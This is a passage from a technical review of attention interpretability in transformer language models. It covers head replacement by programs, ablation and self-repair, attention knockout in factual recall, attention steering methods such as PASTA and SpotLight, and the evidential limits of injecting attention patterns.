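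The question-answering results for GPT-2 and TinyLlama are weak evidence that the programs capture what the heads do, because the models answered about as well without those heads. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that some models improved slightly at low replacement levels, perhaps for the same reason that pruning sometimes helps. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are much better evidence for the programs.

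### Why deleting a head may do no harm

Some heads contribute very little. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For each input, they chose which heads to set to zero. On average they could remove just over 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. A small output was the most reliable sign of an inactive head. Choosing heads by their attention to the first token would have found fewer than 5%. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such heads may be expendable even when the first token remains important to the model.

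In Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues also used, only about 8% of heads were inactive. Inactive heads are therefore unlikely to explain all of the programs' success in that model, although the two experiments measured different things.

Active heads can also seem unnecessary if other heads compensate for their removal, as Kamath and colleagues suspected. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed heads from Pythia-1B one at a time, replacing each head's output with its output on other texts, and examined the tokens where that head had the largest direct effect on the model's output. Removing many of the later-layer heads had less effect than their direct contribution implied, though it usually still caused a small, noticeable loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of this apparent repair occurs because some components already counteract a head's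 contribution in the intact model, and do so less when the head is removed.

Deleting a head by setting its output to zero can also exaggerate its importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Researchers can instead use the component's average output, its output on another text, or the constant that does the least damage. Replacing heads with programs may therefore have worked better than deleting them in GPT-2 and Llama-3B partly because zero was a poor substitute.

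Hassid and colleagues' results suggest that a head's own average attention pattern is a better baseline for judging a program. The average preserves any fixed preference for nearby words or the first token, so a program that outperforms it must be capturing something about how attention varies with the text. If the two perform equally well, the program's rules about words add nothing measurable.

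### Programs written for other heads

For almost every head, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own. This was true of 138 of 144 heads in GPT-2 (95.8%) and 703 of 704 in TinyLlama (99.9%). A head's own program had a mean overlap of 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama, compared with 0.61 and 0.67 for the best available programs.

The matched program can still be a good description, because the researchers measured its overlap with the head directly. With hundreds of candidates, and many heads that attend in similar ways, another program will often fit better. The language models were poor at working out what a particular head does from samples of its attention, and the method succeeded because the search through the library made up for this. An auditor who asked a language model to explain one suspicious head could easily get a plausible program that misplaces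 over half of the head's attention.

A match found by searching is also a less specific explanation. If one program fits dozens of heads moderately well, it describes only what they have in common.

### What the poorly fitted heads may be doing

Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial share of heads have overlaps below 60%, and they mostly blame these heads for the decline in question answering at high replacement levels. Their low overlap may make some of these heads look more complex than they are, because overlap compares attention weights and not their effects.

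*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes an example in a small language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. When one first-layer head processes the word "Democratic", it attends to every earlier copy of that word. All the copies have the same value vector in that layer, so the output is the same as if the word attended only to itself. If the head divides its weight equally among three copies, a program that makes each word attend only to itself would have an overlap of only 0.2 with the head, yet replacing the head with that program would not change the output.

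Other heads may follow a familiar rule only approximately. The same work tested the textbook account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. On tokens where induction is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from unrelated texts. They then restored only the information that the textbook account says these heads need:

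| What the account says | Share of the lost performance restored |
|---|---|
| The values come only from the token itself | 90% |
| The keys come only from a head that attends to the preceding token | 79% |
| The queries come only from the current token | 51% |
| All of these together | 35% |

The heads also used information from other first-layer heads and from the last three tokens, not just one. Two more complicated accounts that included this information restored 86% and 91%. A short program that finds the last occurrence of a word and attends to the next token could look right on a heatmap but omit most of what makes the head work.

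Some rules are hard to see in samples. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, split the outputs of GPT-2's heads into features and looked for combinations of earlier features that activate them. In one simple rule, a feature activates at "then" if "If" came earlier. Around 100 such rules were enough to describe most features fairly well, but the fit was worse in higher layers.

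Friedman and colleagues also found rules that depend on something being absent. One feature responds to the end of a web address unless "twitter" appears in the text, which draws attention away from the rest of the address and suppresses the feature. A person or a language model could easily miss this rule when looking at examples in which the feature is active, because those examples don't show what would have suppressed it. Another feature becomes stronger the more often "games" appears. Friedman and colleagues tested whether their rules predict when a feature is active, but they did not run GPT-2 on the rules, so their evidence is about describing the model and not about replacing parts of it.

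### Turning a whole model into a program

Replacing attention weights leaves the value vectors and feed-forward networks unexplained. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to replace those components too. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and averaging their contents. The researchers translated small GPT-2-style models into a version of RASP, then removed every part they could without changing the model's answers much.

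The translated program can be very long. A four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the researchers cut to three. The short program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the most common one.

They fitted the simplified programs to the original model's outputs rather than to the correct answers, so a program had to reproduce the model's mistakes as well. They counted a program as successful if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. This test is demanding because an input counted as a match only if the program agreed with the model at every position that mattered.

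The method worked only on models that could handle longer inputs than those in training. It succeeded on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on nine of 14 tasks involving simple formal languages, all of which had models that could handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think the models that could not handle longer inputs rely on tangled shortcuts that have no short program. That is plausible, but the failures on the other five formal-language tasks show that the method can also fail for other reasons, such as a poor approximation of the step that rescales hidden states.

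Developers can design a model to make it easier to extract code from it. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a Discrete Transformer and trained it towards clear-cut choices that they could convert into code. The resulting programs describe that model, but they are weak evidence of how an ordinary transformer would solve the same task.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a string without repeated tokens is the standard induction rule. It matched their small copying model on at least 90% of inputs. But in the two-layer language model trained on ordinary web text, the same rule accounted for only 35% of what the induction heads contributed.

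## Does redirecting a trained model's attention change its behaviour as predicted?

If attention explains a model's behaviour, redirecting it should change that behaviour in a predictable direction. This test is stricter than the permutation tests of 2019, in which researchers checked only whether shuffling the weights changed the model's output. Researchers have run the stricter test on trained language models by blocking attention between chosen positions, adding a bias to the scores before the softmax, or rescaling the weights of chosen heads. Their predictions have mostly held when the target was a fact or an instruction in the prompt, but failed when the targets were articles, prepositions and punctuation.

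### Blocking attention during factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). They used a method called attention knockout. To stop position r from attending to position c, they changed one score in every head of a layer:

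score(r, c) = −∞

This works like the masks used for injection, except that the model has already finished training.

The experiment used a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each tested on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. A decoder predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last position, so the experiment blocked that position from attending either to the statement's subject ("Beats Music") or to the rest of the statement. Because information can bypass a single blocked layer, the block covered nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

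Blocking the last position's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The effects peaked in the same order in statements that mention the subject later. The last position apparently first receives information about which fact is needed, and then gets the answer from the subject.

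A separate measurement supports this account. Geva and colleagues translated the output of each attention layer at the last position into words. For 68.2% of the statements, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer. This happened in the same layers where blocking the subject harmed the model's predictions most. The figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked the subject throughout.

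These results are strong evidence that the models depend on attention from the last position to the subject. They are less informative about heatmaps, because Geva and colleagues chose positions by their role in the sentence, not by the size of their attention weights. Much of the processing also happens before attention moves the answer. When the team cancelled ten consecutive early feed-forward updates to the subject's hidden state, the share of subject-related words they could read from it fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled the attention updates. But in models based on Qwen, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks at the subject's last token, so the relative contribution of the two varies between models.

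### Adding a bias and rescaling weights

Steering makes a smaller change than blocking. One way to steer is to add a constant B to the scores of the chosen tokens before the softmax. If those tokens originally received a share s of a head's attention, their new share is:

new share = s·eᴮ / (s·eᴮ + 1 − s)

With B = 2, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.45, but a share of 0.01 becomes only 0.07. The same bias can therefore transform one head and barely affect another. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) turns the formula round to find the bias that produces a target share u:

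B = ln(u / (1 − u)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

Raising a share from 0.10 to 0.30 takes a bias of 1.35.

The other way is to change the weights after the softmax. In chosen heads, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiplied the weight of every token outside the marked text by a small number α, then divided the whole row by its new total C:

- new weight of a marked token = old weight / C
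- new weight of any other token = α × old weight / C

This gives the same weights as adding −ln α to the scores of the marked tokens. The methods differ in which heads they change and how strongly, and both choices matter a great deal. Zhang, Singh and colleagues set α to 0.01, equivalent to a bias of 4.6, which would raise a 0.10 share of attention to 0.92.

### Steering selected heads towards marked text

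Zhang, Singh and colleagues named their method PASTA. To choose which heads to steer, they steered each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and ranked the heads by the model's performance. They kept only the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, steering 50 to 100 of them worked best.

One task tested whether a prompt could override what the model had learned in training. The prompt said that Kevin Garnett was previously a professional basketball player and is currently a professional baseball player. The researchers marked the second statement, then checked whether the model gave "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball". The table shows LLaMA-7B's results, in per cent.

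| Task | No steering | Heads chosen on the other tasks | Heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the new fact | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Name a person's occupation from a biography | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Change "he" and "she" to "they" | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Answer in JSON, a data format | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Give the correct occupation in JSON | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |

Every change is in the predicted direction except one in the last row. There, the steered model produced valid JSON more often but gave the correct occupation less often. The same thing happened more severely in GPT-J with heads chosen on all four tasks, where valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5% while correct answers fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering had moved attention to the instruction and away from the biography, which contained the answer.

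The middle column is a fairly easy test of whether the chosen heads suit new tasks, since three of the four tasks use the same collection of biographies. The original pronoun score is also flawed because it counts an empty answer, which contains no unchanged pronouns, as a success. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a score that also requires the answer to keep the original content.

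Li, Niu and colleagues steer the keys instead of the weights, so the software never has to store the full table of attention. In simplified form:

new key = k + g·Pk

Pk is the part of the key k that lies in certain directions, and g sets how much to stretch it. The researchers learned these directions from prompts that paired the same sentence with a relevant or an irrelevant question. They steered only the heads whose keys changed most between the relevant and irrelevant questions. These heads were mainly in the middle and later layers.

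Their controls are particularly useful. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, again in per cent and with the new pronoun score.

| Keys stretched | Heads steered | Prefer the new fact | Name the occupation | Change pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0 | 79.8 | 93.1 |
| In learned directions | Selected | 99.0 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| In random directions | Selected | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.4 |
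| In random directions | All | 86.1 | 71.8 | 42.0 |

Steering the selected heads in random directions produced most of the gain on new facts. That task evidently requires only roughly directing attention towards the marked text, although in Gemma3-12B random directions reached 63.1%, compared with 98.9% for learned ones. Changing pronouns is easier to disrupt, and steering every head in random directions ruined performance on that task. Li, Niu and colleagues conclude that both the learned directions and the selection of heads are essential. But they did not test learned directions in all heads, and in Qwen3-14B random directions worked better on new facts when steering all heads than when steering only the selected ones.

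The Garnett results show that a model can use a new fact when pushed to, but not that too little attention caused the original mistakes. The feed-forward networks might have supplied "basketball" so strongly that ordinary attention to "baseball" could not outweigh it.

### Steering every head

Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads made its JSON answers worse than no steering. Two later methods steer every head in every layer and still improve performance, but their steering is weaker.

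Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, add a bias only where the marked text receives less than a target share of a head's attention:

B = ln(target share / current share)

SpotLight adds a bias to a head's attention when the share going to the instructions is below a target, usually 0.1. A head that gives them a share of 0.02 gets a bias of ln 5, which raises the share to 0.093. A head already above 0.1 keeps its own weights. The tests covered seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as "write in more than 400 words", Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction on 42% of prompts without SpotLight and 51% with it. With PASTA, it reached 44%. SpotLight improved Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%.

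They also marked the supporting facts in HotpotQA, where a model must combine two relevant paragraphs out of ten. The share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly rose from 54% to 59%, while PASTA left it at 54%. Someone had to know which facts were relevant to mark them, so the result is better evidence about what attention does than about how well the method would work in practice.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add the same constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head. Compared with giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct the instruction alone, this raised average success at adopting an emotional tone from 69% to 88% and at adopting a persona from 86% to 92.5%. Accuracy at answering questions stayed at 62.5%.

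They explain both the gains and the side effects as competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. A larger bias makes it harder for other text to override the instruction, but too large a bias suppresses details the model needs. For example, they told the model to sound sad and asked how it defines art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, it gave a sad answer about art. With a target of 0.4, it wrote about being sad and didn't answer the question.

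### A case where the prediction failed

Dangal and Shakya used the same kind of constant bias, in every head and layer, to raise attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. If these function words relay information along a sentence, more attention to them should help a model to use earlier context. It did not:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None |
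| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40–90 |

OPT-1.3B had seemed the most likely to benefit from the bias, because replacing prepositions in its input with line breaks usually hurt its predictions more than replacing random content words did. The bias changed where the model did well but did not improve its overall performance.

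The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B is doubtful. The largest harm came with a bias of only 0.1, which multiplies a token's weight by at most 1.11. The researchers call a result from two seeds preliminary, and they don't define what these points measure.

At the strongest bias, B = 2, Dangal and Shakya measured a rise in attention to function words five tokens back of 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These figures look too small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. Within one row of attention weights, a rise of 16–24% is then possible only if function words already held around 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, is also its average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have mixed function words with others. The real shift would then be larger, which would make the lack of benefit more striking. But they checked the shift only at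 five tokens, and attention may hardly have moved at distances of 40–90 tokens.

Dangal and Shakya suggest that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive. They cite a test in which they inserted commas at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while random content words inserted at random places lowered it by 0.029. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, however, the commas improved the correct word's rank.

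A related possible explanation is that extra attention to "the" or "of" moves little information because these words have short value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words tend to have short value vectors in BERT, but the same may not be true of these decoders. Under either explanation, the experiment is evidence against the idea that function words relay information through attention, but not against the importance of attention to other tokens.

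### Why selective and uniform steering disagree

Because heads have different functions, a uniform bias may help some and disrupt others. The average effect could then be close to zero even though attention matters in both groups. This could have happened in Dangal and Shakya's experiment, which didn't test heads or layers separately. Their models were also small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and weren't instruction-tuned.

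Using the same bias for every head can't by itself explain that result, though, because Guardieiro and colleagues did the same and got a benefit. The choice of tokens and the strength of the bias matter too. The table shows how the different settings would change the attention of three heads that initially give the marked text 0.1%, 2% or 10% of their attention.

| Method | Heads steered | From 0.1% | From 2% | From 10% |
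|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangal and Shakya, B = 2 | All | 0.7% | 13% | 45% |
| Guardieiro and colleagues, strongest setting | All | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues, α = 0.01 | Selected | 9% | 67% | 92% |
| Venkateswaran and Contractor, target of 0.1 | All | 9% | 9% | 10% |

PASTA shifts attention so strongly that applying it to every head would leave many with little attention for anything else. This is probably why Zhang, Singh and colleagues needed to select heads while the others did not. SpotLight has little effect on heads that already attend to the instruction and the most effect on those that barely do. With a target of 0.4, every head gives the instruction at least 29% of its attention, including heads whose function has nothing to do with instructions. A constant bias barely changes such heads, which may be why Guardieiro and colleagues' model kept answering the question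 about art.

The choice of which text to steer towards matters for a similar reason. Models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt. Li, Niu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Steering attention towards roughly the middle 20 passages made the models better at finding answers there, but steering it towards all 30 slightly worsened the problem. Attention is relative, so boosting every passage equally would not change how much attention each passage gets compared with the others.

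### How other components compensate

Steering or blocking one head can have less effect than expected because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knock out one attention layer, another can increase its effect on the output. A layer that matters in the intact model may therefore look dispensable when it is removed, which makes it hard to say which component is responsible for an answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds such compensation across model sizes and families.

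The word "compensate" suggests a reserve that switches on after damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this by changing a component gradually instead of removing it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two feed-forward neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers varied that signal with a dial, λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict:

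contribution = own part + γ·λ

The components' contributions changed almost linearly as the neuron's signal weakened, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would show a flat contribution and then a jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they already opposed the neuron's signal in the intact model and did so less as it weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten attention heads tested on a different task behaved the same way.

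If steered heads have similar counterweights, raising a head's contribution would also strengthen its counterweight, so steering would have less effect than the change in attention suggests. This might be one reason steering a single head in a single layer often made Llama 3.1 8B worse at following instructions in Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, while steering one head position across all layers helped. However, steering a single head in one layer could also fail because the intervention is too small or targets the wrong head.

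### Attention patterns the model never met in training

Steering, like replacing heads with programs, risks spoofing, in which unfamiliar values give later layers misleading input. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. On the dial in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, λ = 0 is the midpoint, 4, and each step of 1 here changes the neuron's value by 1. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to remove it, corresponds to λ = −4. This is far outside the natural range of −1 to 1, so the result partly reflects how the model handles an extreme input.

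Attention steering is in one respect less drastic than methods that add an artificial vector to the hidden states, because a steered head still outputs a weighted average of real value vectors. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that this is why attention steering kept their model's text fluent at strengths where those methods made it repetitive.

Even when a steered head outputs an average of vectors the model normally produces, that average can differ from what later layers normally receive. If steering moves a head's attention from an attention sink to an instruction, the head adds content where it would normally add very little. Strong steering does this to hundreds of heads at once. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that an extreme target made Qwen2.5 7B incoherent, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues advise against setting α to zero because it removes all other context from the steered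 heads.

Poor output after steering may therefore come from spoofing or from lost information. Steering towards irrelevant text, with the same strength and in the same heads, would help to tell these causes apart because it would disturb the model without highlighting anything useful. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave tests with unimportant text for future work.

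## What does a gain from injection show about how a model reasons?

Steering and replacement change the model that researchers want to explain. Injection is followed by further training, so the model that scores higher is not the one in which they found the pattern. Li and colleagues found a "same word" pattern in BERTSum. If a summarizer improves with that pattern, the conclusion that BERTSum picks sentences by matching words still depends on five claims, which need different tests.

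| Claim | What would support it | Does injection support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the pattern occurs in the original model | Measuring how much attention follows it across many texts | No, this measurement comes before injection |
| Learning: the pattern helps a new model learn the task | Training models with the pattern, with no pattern and with control patterns | Yes, but without controls any restriction might have helped |
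| Use: the new model uses the pattern | Altering the injected heads after training | Only with this extra test |
| Reliance: the original model relied on the pattern | Altering the pattern in the original, without retraining | No |
| Reason: the original relied on it for the reason people suppose | Predicting how particular outputs change when particular information changes | No |

The claims about learning and use concern a new model, so they can be true even if the original ignored the pattern.

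### The best case for injection as evidence

Li and colleagues found their patterns by looking at five examples per task, and injecting the patterns then improved models on two datasets the researchers had not inspected. Extra heads without patterns barely changed BERTSum's score on CNN/DM, and heads with patterns had far higher importance scores. This is good evidence that the patterns contain information about the tasks and that the new models use it. It also makes it somewhat more likely that the original BERTSum relied on the patterns, because its training rewarded anything that helped with summarization and some of its important heads already followed them.

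The size of a gain, however, is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a pattern. In the original models, matching-token heads ranked as more important for summarization than for topic segmentation. Injecting the matching-token pattern alone produced the opposite ordering, although the tasks differ in many ways. In segmentation, it raised F1 by 0.051, or 91% of the gain from all the patterns together. In summarization, it supplied 3% of the full gain in ROUGE-1 without trigram blocking and 78% with it.

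Changing a model before training gives stronger evidence when a theory predicts a specific result. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) investigates why language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. This ability appears abruptly during training, at the same time as induction heads, but never develops much in one-layer models. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally requires an earlier layer. The researchers therefore made each key a learned blend of the keys at its own position and the previous position. If induction heads were responsible, one-layer models should now develop the ability, and they did. Deeper models developed it earlier in training than they had without the change.

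The researchers still rated the evidence from the changed architecture only "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. They rated the evidence from removing induction heads from trained attention-only models "strong". The changed architecture shows that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, but an ordinary large model might also use other mechanisms.

### Does injection make a model more interpretable?

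Li and colleagues make a different argument for injection, based on a framework by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*. The framework judges an interpretation by three standards:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model fits the data.
- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- **Relevancy** is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

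Li and colleagues argue that injection improves predictive accuracy, citing higher scores. They say it also improves descriptive accuracy because the attention weights now explicitly encode useful relations between tokens. They consider the patterns relevant because people discovered them and checked their importance for the task.

The argument about predictive accuracy is sound, but the one about descriptive accuracy applies mainly to the new model. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish building a model that is easy to interpret from analysing one that already exists. Injection builds a new model, so describing that model more accurately doesn't improve our description of BERTSum.

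Even for the new model, the description is incomplete. Injection limits which tokens each injected head can attend to, but training still determines the value vectors. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that they know "with certainty" what information each injected head encodes.

Heads that attend to an earlier copy of a word can do very different things with it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere together and Mary then gives something to John, where the model has to predict the final "John". Some heads attend from the second "Mary" to the first and pass on the position of the repeated name. Others attend to "John" and copy it to the output, and a third group lowers the probability of "John".

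In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the heads that lower probabilities. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and reduces that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. A heatmap shows strong attention to "love", so a reader could easily assume that the head promotes it.

To test their account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except attending to words the model is already predicting and suppressing them. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities. Because their account specifies both where the head attends and what it outputs, and they tested it in the original model, this result is much closer to evidence for the reason claim than a gain from injection is.

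Murdoch and colleagues also note that people sometimes use interpretations simply to improve predictions, as injection does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), a related paper on scoring input features, argues that the right method depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. A gain from injection is mainly evidence about the data. It shows that matching words help to identify sentences that belong in a summary, but BERTSum might identify those sentences in another way.

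### Other explanations for a gain

An injected pattern might help a small model by leaving it less to learn. Liu and Lapata found that their small transformer favoured early sentences when choosing what to put in a summary, while BERTSum's choices were spread through the article more like the ideal ones. A pattern could help a small model rely less on early sentences, even if BERTSum did so by other means.

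Sparse attention could also act as regularization, which limits how closely a model fits accidental features of its training data. Murdoch and colleagues point out that sparsity can improve predictions when the problem depends on only a few signals. But sparsity alone explains the results poorly, since tripling it in the 12-head summarizers barely changed ROUGE-1, and the very sparse positional patterns did not help on their own.

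An injected pattern may also improve results because it suits the final classifier. This would be consistent with the high importance of the same-sentence head just before the summarizer's classifier. Adding the same-sentence pattern to the matching-token pattern raised the summarizer's ROUGE-1 by 0.81 without trigram blocking and 0.17 with it. In segmentation, where the classifier predicts whether a boundary separates two stretches of text, adding it lowered F1 by 0.004. The pattern might therefore help gather information where the summarizer's classifier uses it, in which case the gain would reveal little about how BERTSum compares sentences.

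Finally, the rest of the model can adapt to an imposed attention pattern and solve the task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. Models with learned attention and models with constant attention both represented the numbers as points on circles. Zhong and colleagues reported that a model with learned attention added the angles of the two points, a method they call Clock. A model with constant attention averaged the two points and worked out the answer from their midpoint, a method they call Pizza. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

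Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the neurons behind each learned representation, compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. The dispute is about how the models work internally. Both kinds can do modular addition whichever side is right, so a good score with an imposed attention pattern could not have settled it.

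A similar problem arises with matching brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The obvious way to check is to keep a stack of open brackets, which a transformer might do by attending to the last bracket still open. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models to at least 97% accuracy, but the second layer's attention typically did not follow that pattern. They proved that even uniform attention in that layer can be enough for perfect predictions.

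According to a proof by Wen and colleagues, the property that matters is balance, which means that a matched pair of brackets should cancel out and have no effect on later predictions. They then added a training penalty that pushed attention towards balance, and the models handled longer strings better. This gain shows that balance is useful for the task. Their evidence that ordinary models also use balance comes from a separate finding that, among models trained without the penalty, the more balanced ones generalised better.

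### A gain when the original goes by position

A small invented example shows how a pattern can pass several tests and still give the wrong explanation. A model reads three short sentences and has to pick the one that shares the most words with the others. In 80% of the texts, that is the first sentence. Here are two of them:

- "Tom saw Anna. Anna bought bread. Tom saw rain." The answer is the first sentence.
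- "Anna bought bread. Tom saw rain. Tom saw Anna." The answer is the third.

The original model has one attention head, in which every word attends only to itself and passes on its position. The classifier receives only the head's output and chooses the sentence with the earliest words, which is always the first sentence. This choice is right 80% of the time.

This head gets the highest possible score for the matching-token pattern, because every word matches itself. Six of the nine words in each text occur twice, and all their attention goes to a matching word, so the global relevance is 6/9, or 0.67. The head is also important, since deleting it would reduce the model's accuracy to 33%, the level of random guessing.

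Now suppose someone trains a copy in which the head must divide each word's attention equally among all occurrences of that word. The copy can detect which words recur in other sentences, and it learns to pick the right sentence every time, raising accuracy from 80% to 100%. The pattern occurs in the original, in a head the original depends on, and it helps the copy learn and perform the task. But the original never compares words in different sentences.

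The heads that Li and colleagues found are more complicated than this, since "photo" attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word. But neither global relevance nor importance would have ruled out the invented model, and the gain from injection would have made the wrong explanation more convincing.

### No gain when the original already has the pattern

Suppose instead that the original model has already learned to compare words across sentences and scores 100%. A copy trained with the pattern injected also scores 100%, so injection brings no gain even though the original relies completely on the pattern.

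| | Original goes by position | Original compares words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a copy trained with the pattern | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from injection | 20 points | None |
| Accuracy of the original without its head | 33% | 33% |

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) observed something close to this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, where they trained two-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look back. Its induction heads depended on first-layer heads that attend to the preceding token.

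Singh and colleagues gave one first-layer head a perfect preceding-token pattern from the start of training. The loss still went through a long plateau and then fell suddenly, much as before. When they also supplied the content the head should copy, and kept it separate from the rest of the hidden state, the fall took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The attention pattern was part of how the model solved the task, but supplying it made little difference until the head also had the right content to copy.

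### Necessary and sufficient heads

A component is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the others. Singh and colleagues tested both in their trained model. Removing any one second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it only to about 98%. When they kept one head and removed the others, the strongest reached about 98%, and several others also did well on their own.

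The heads add to one another and overlap, so a test of reliance should include both removing heads one at a time and removing all but one. Someone who used only the first method might conclude that most heads do nothing, or, with only the second, that the strongest does nearly everything.

Injection shows that a new model can do well with the pattern, which is closer to evidence of sufficiency than of necessity. It doesn't show that the original model needed the pattern or had no other way to get the same information.

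### Interchange interventions

Removing a head shows whether it matters, but not what information it contributes. In the invented example, removal gave 33% whether the original used position or compared words. An interchange intervention can distinguish these two cases. It takes an internal value that the model computed for one input, puts it into the model's run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as an explanation predicts.

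*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result in a particular place and then adds the third. For the input (4, 5, 6), the stored value should represent 4 + 5 = 9. Copying that value into the same place during the run on (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the place stored only the first number, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network did not use that place, the output would still be 6.

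The same test works on the invented summarizer. The model reads the text that begins "Tom saw Anna", but receives the head's output from the text that ends with "Tom saw Anna". A model that compares words should pick the third sentence, while the model that goes by position will still pick the first, because the positions run from 1 to 9 in both texts.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a hard test of logical inference, on which a fine-tuned BERT was 88% accurate and an LSTM 46%. BERT's score suggested that it might have learned something like the tree-shaped procedure used to label the data. They tested this hypothesis with swaps and found that BERT had partly learned that structure, while the LSTM showed no sign of it. A gain from injection can likewise suggest a hypothesis about how a model reasons, which should then be tested.

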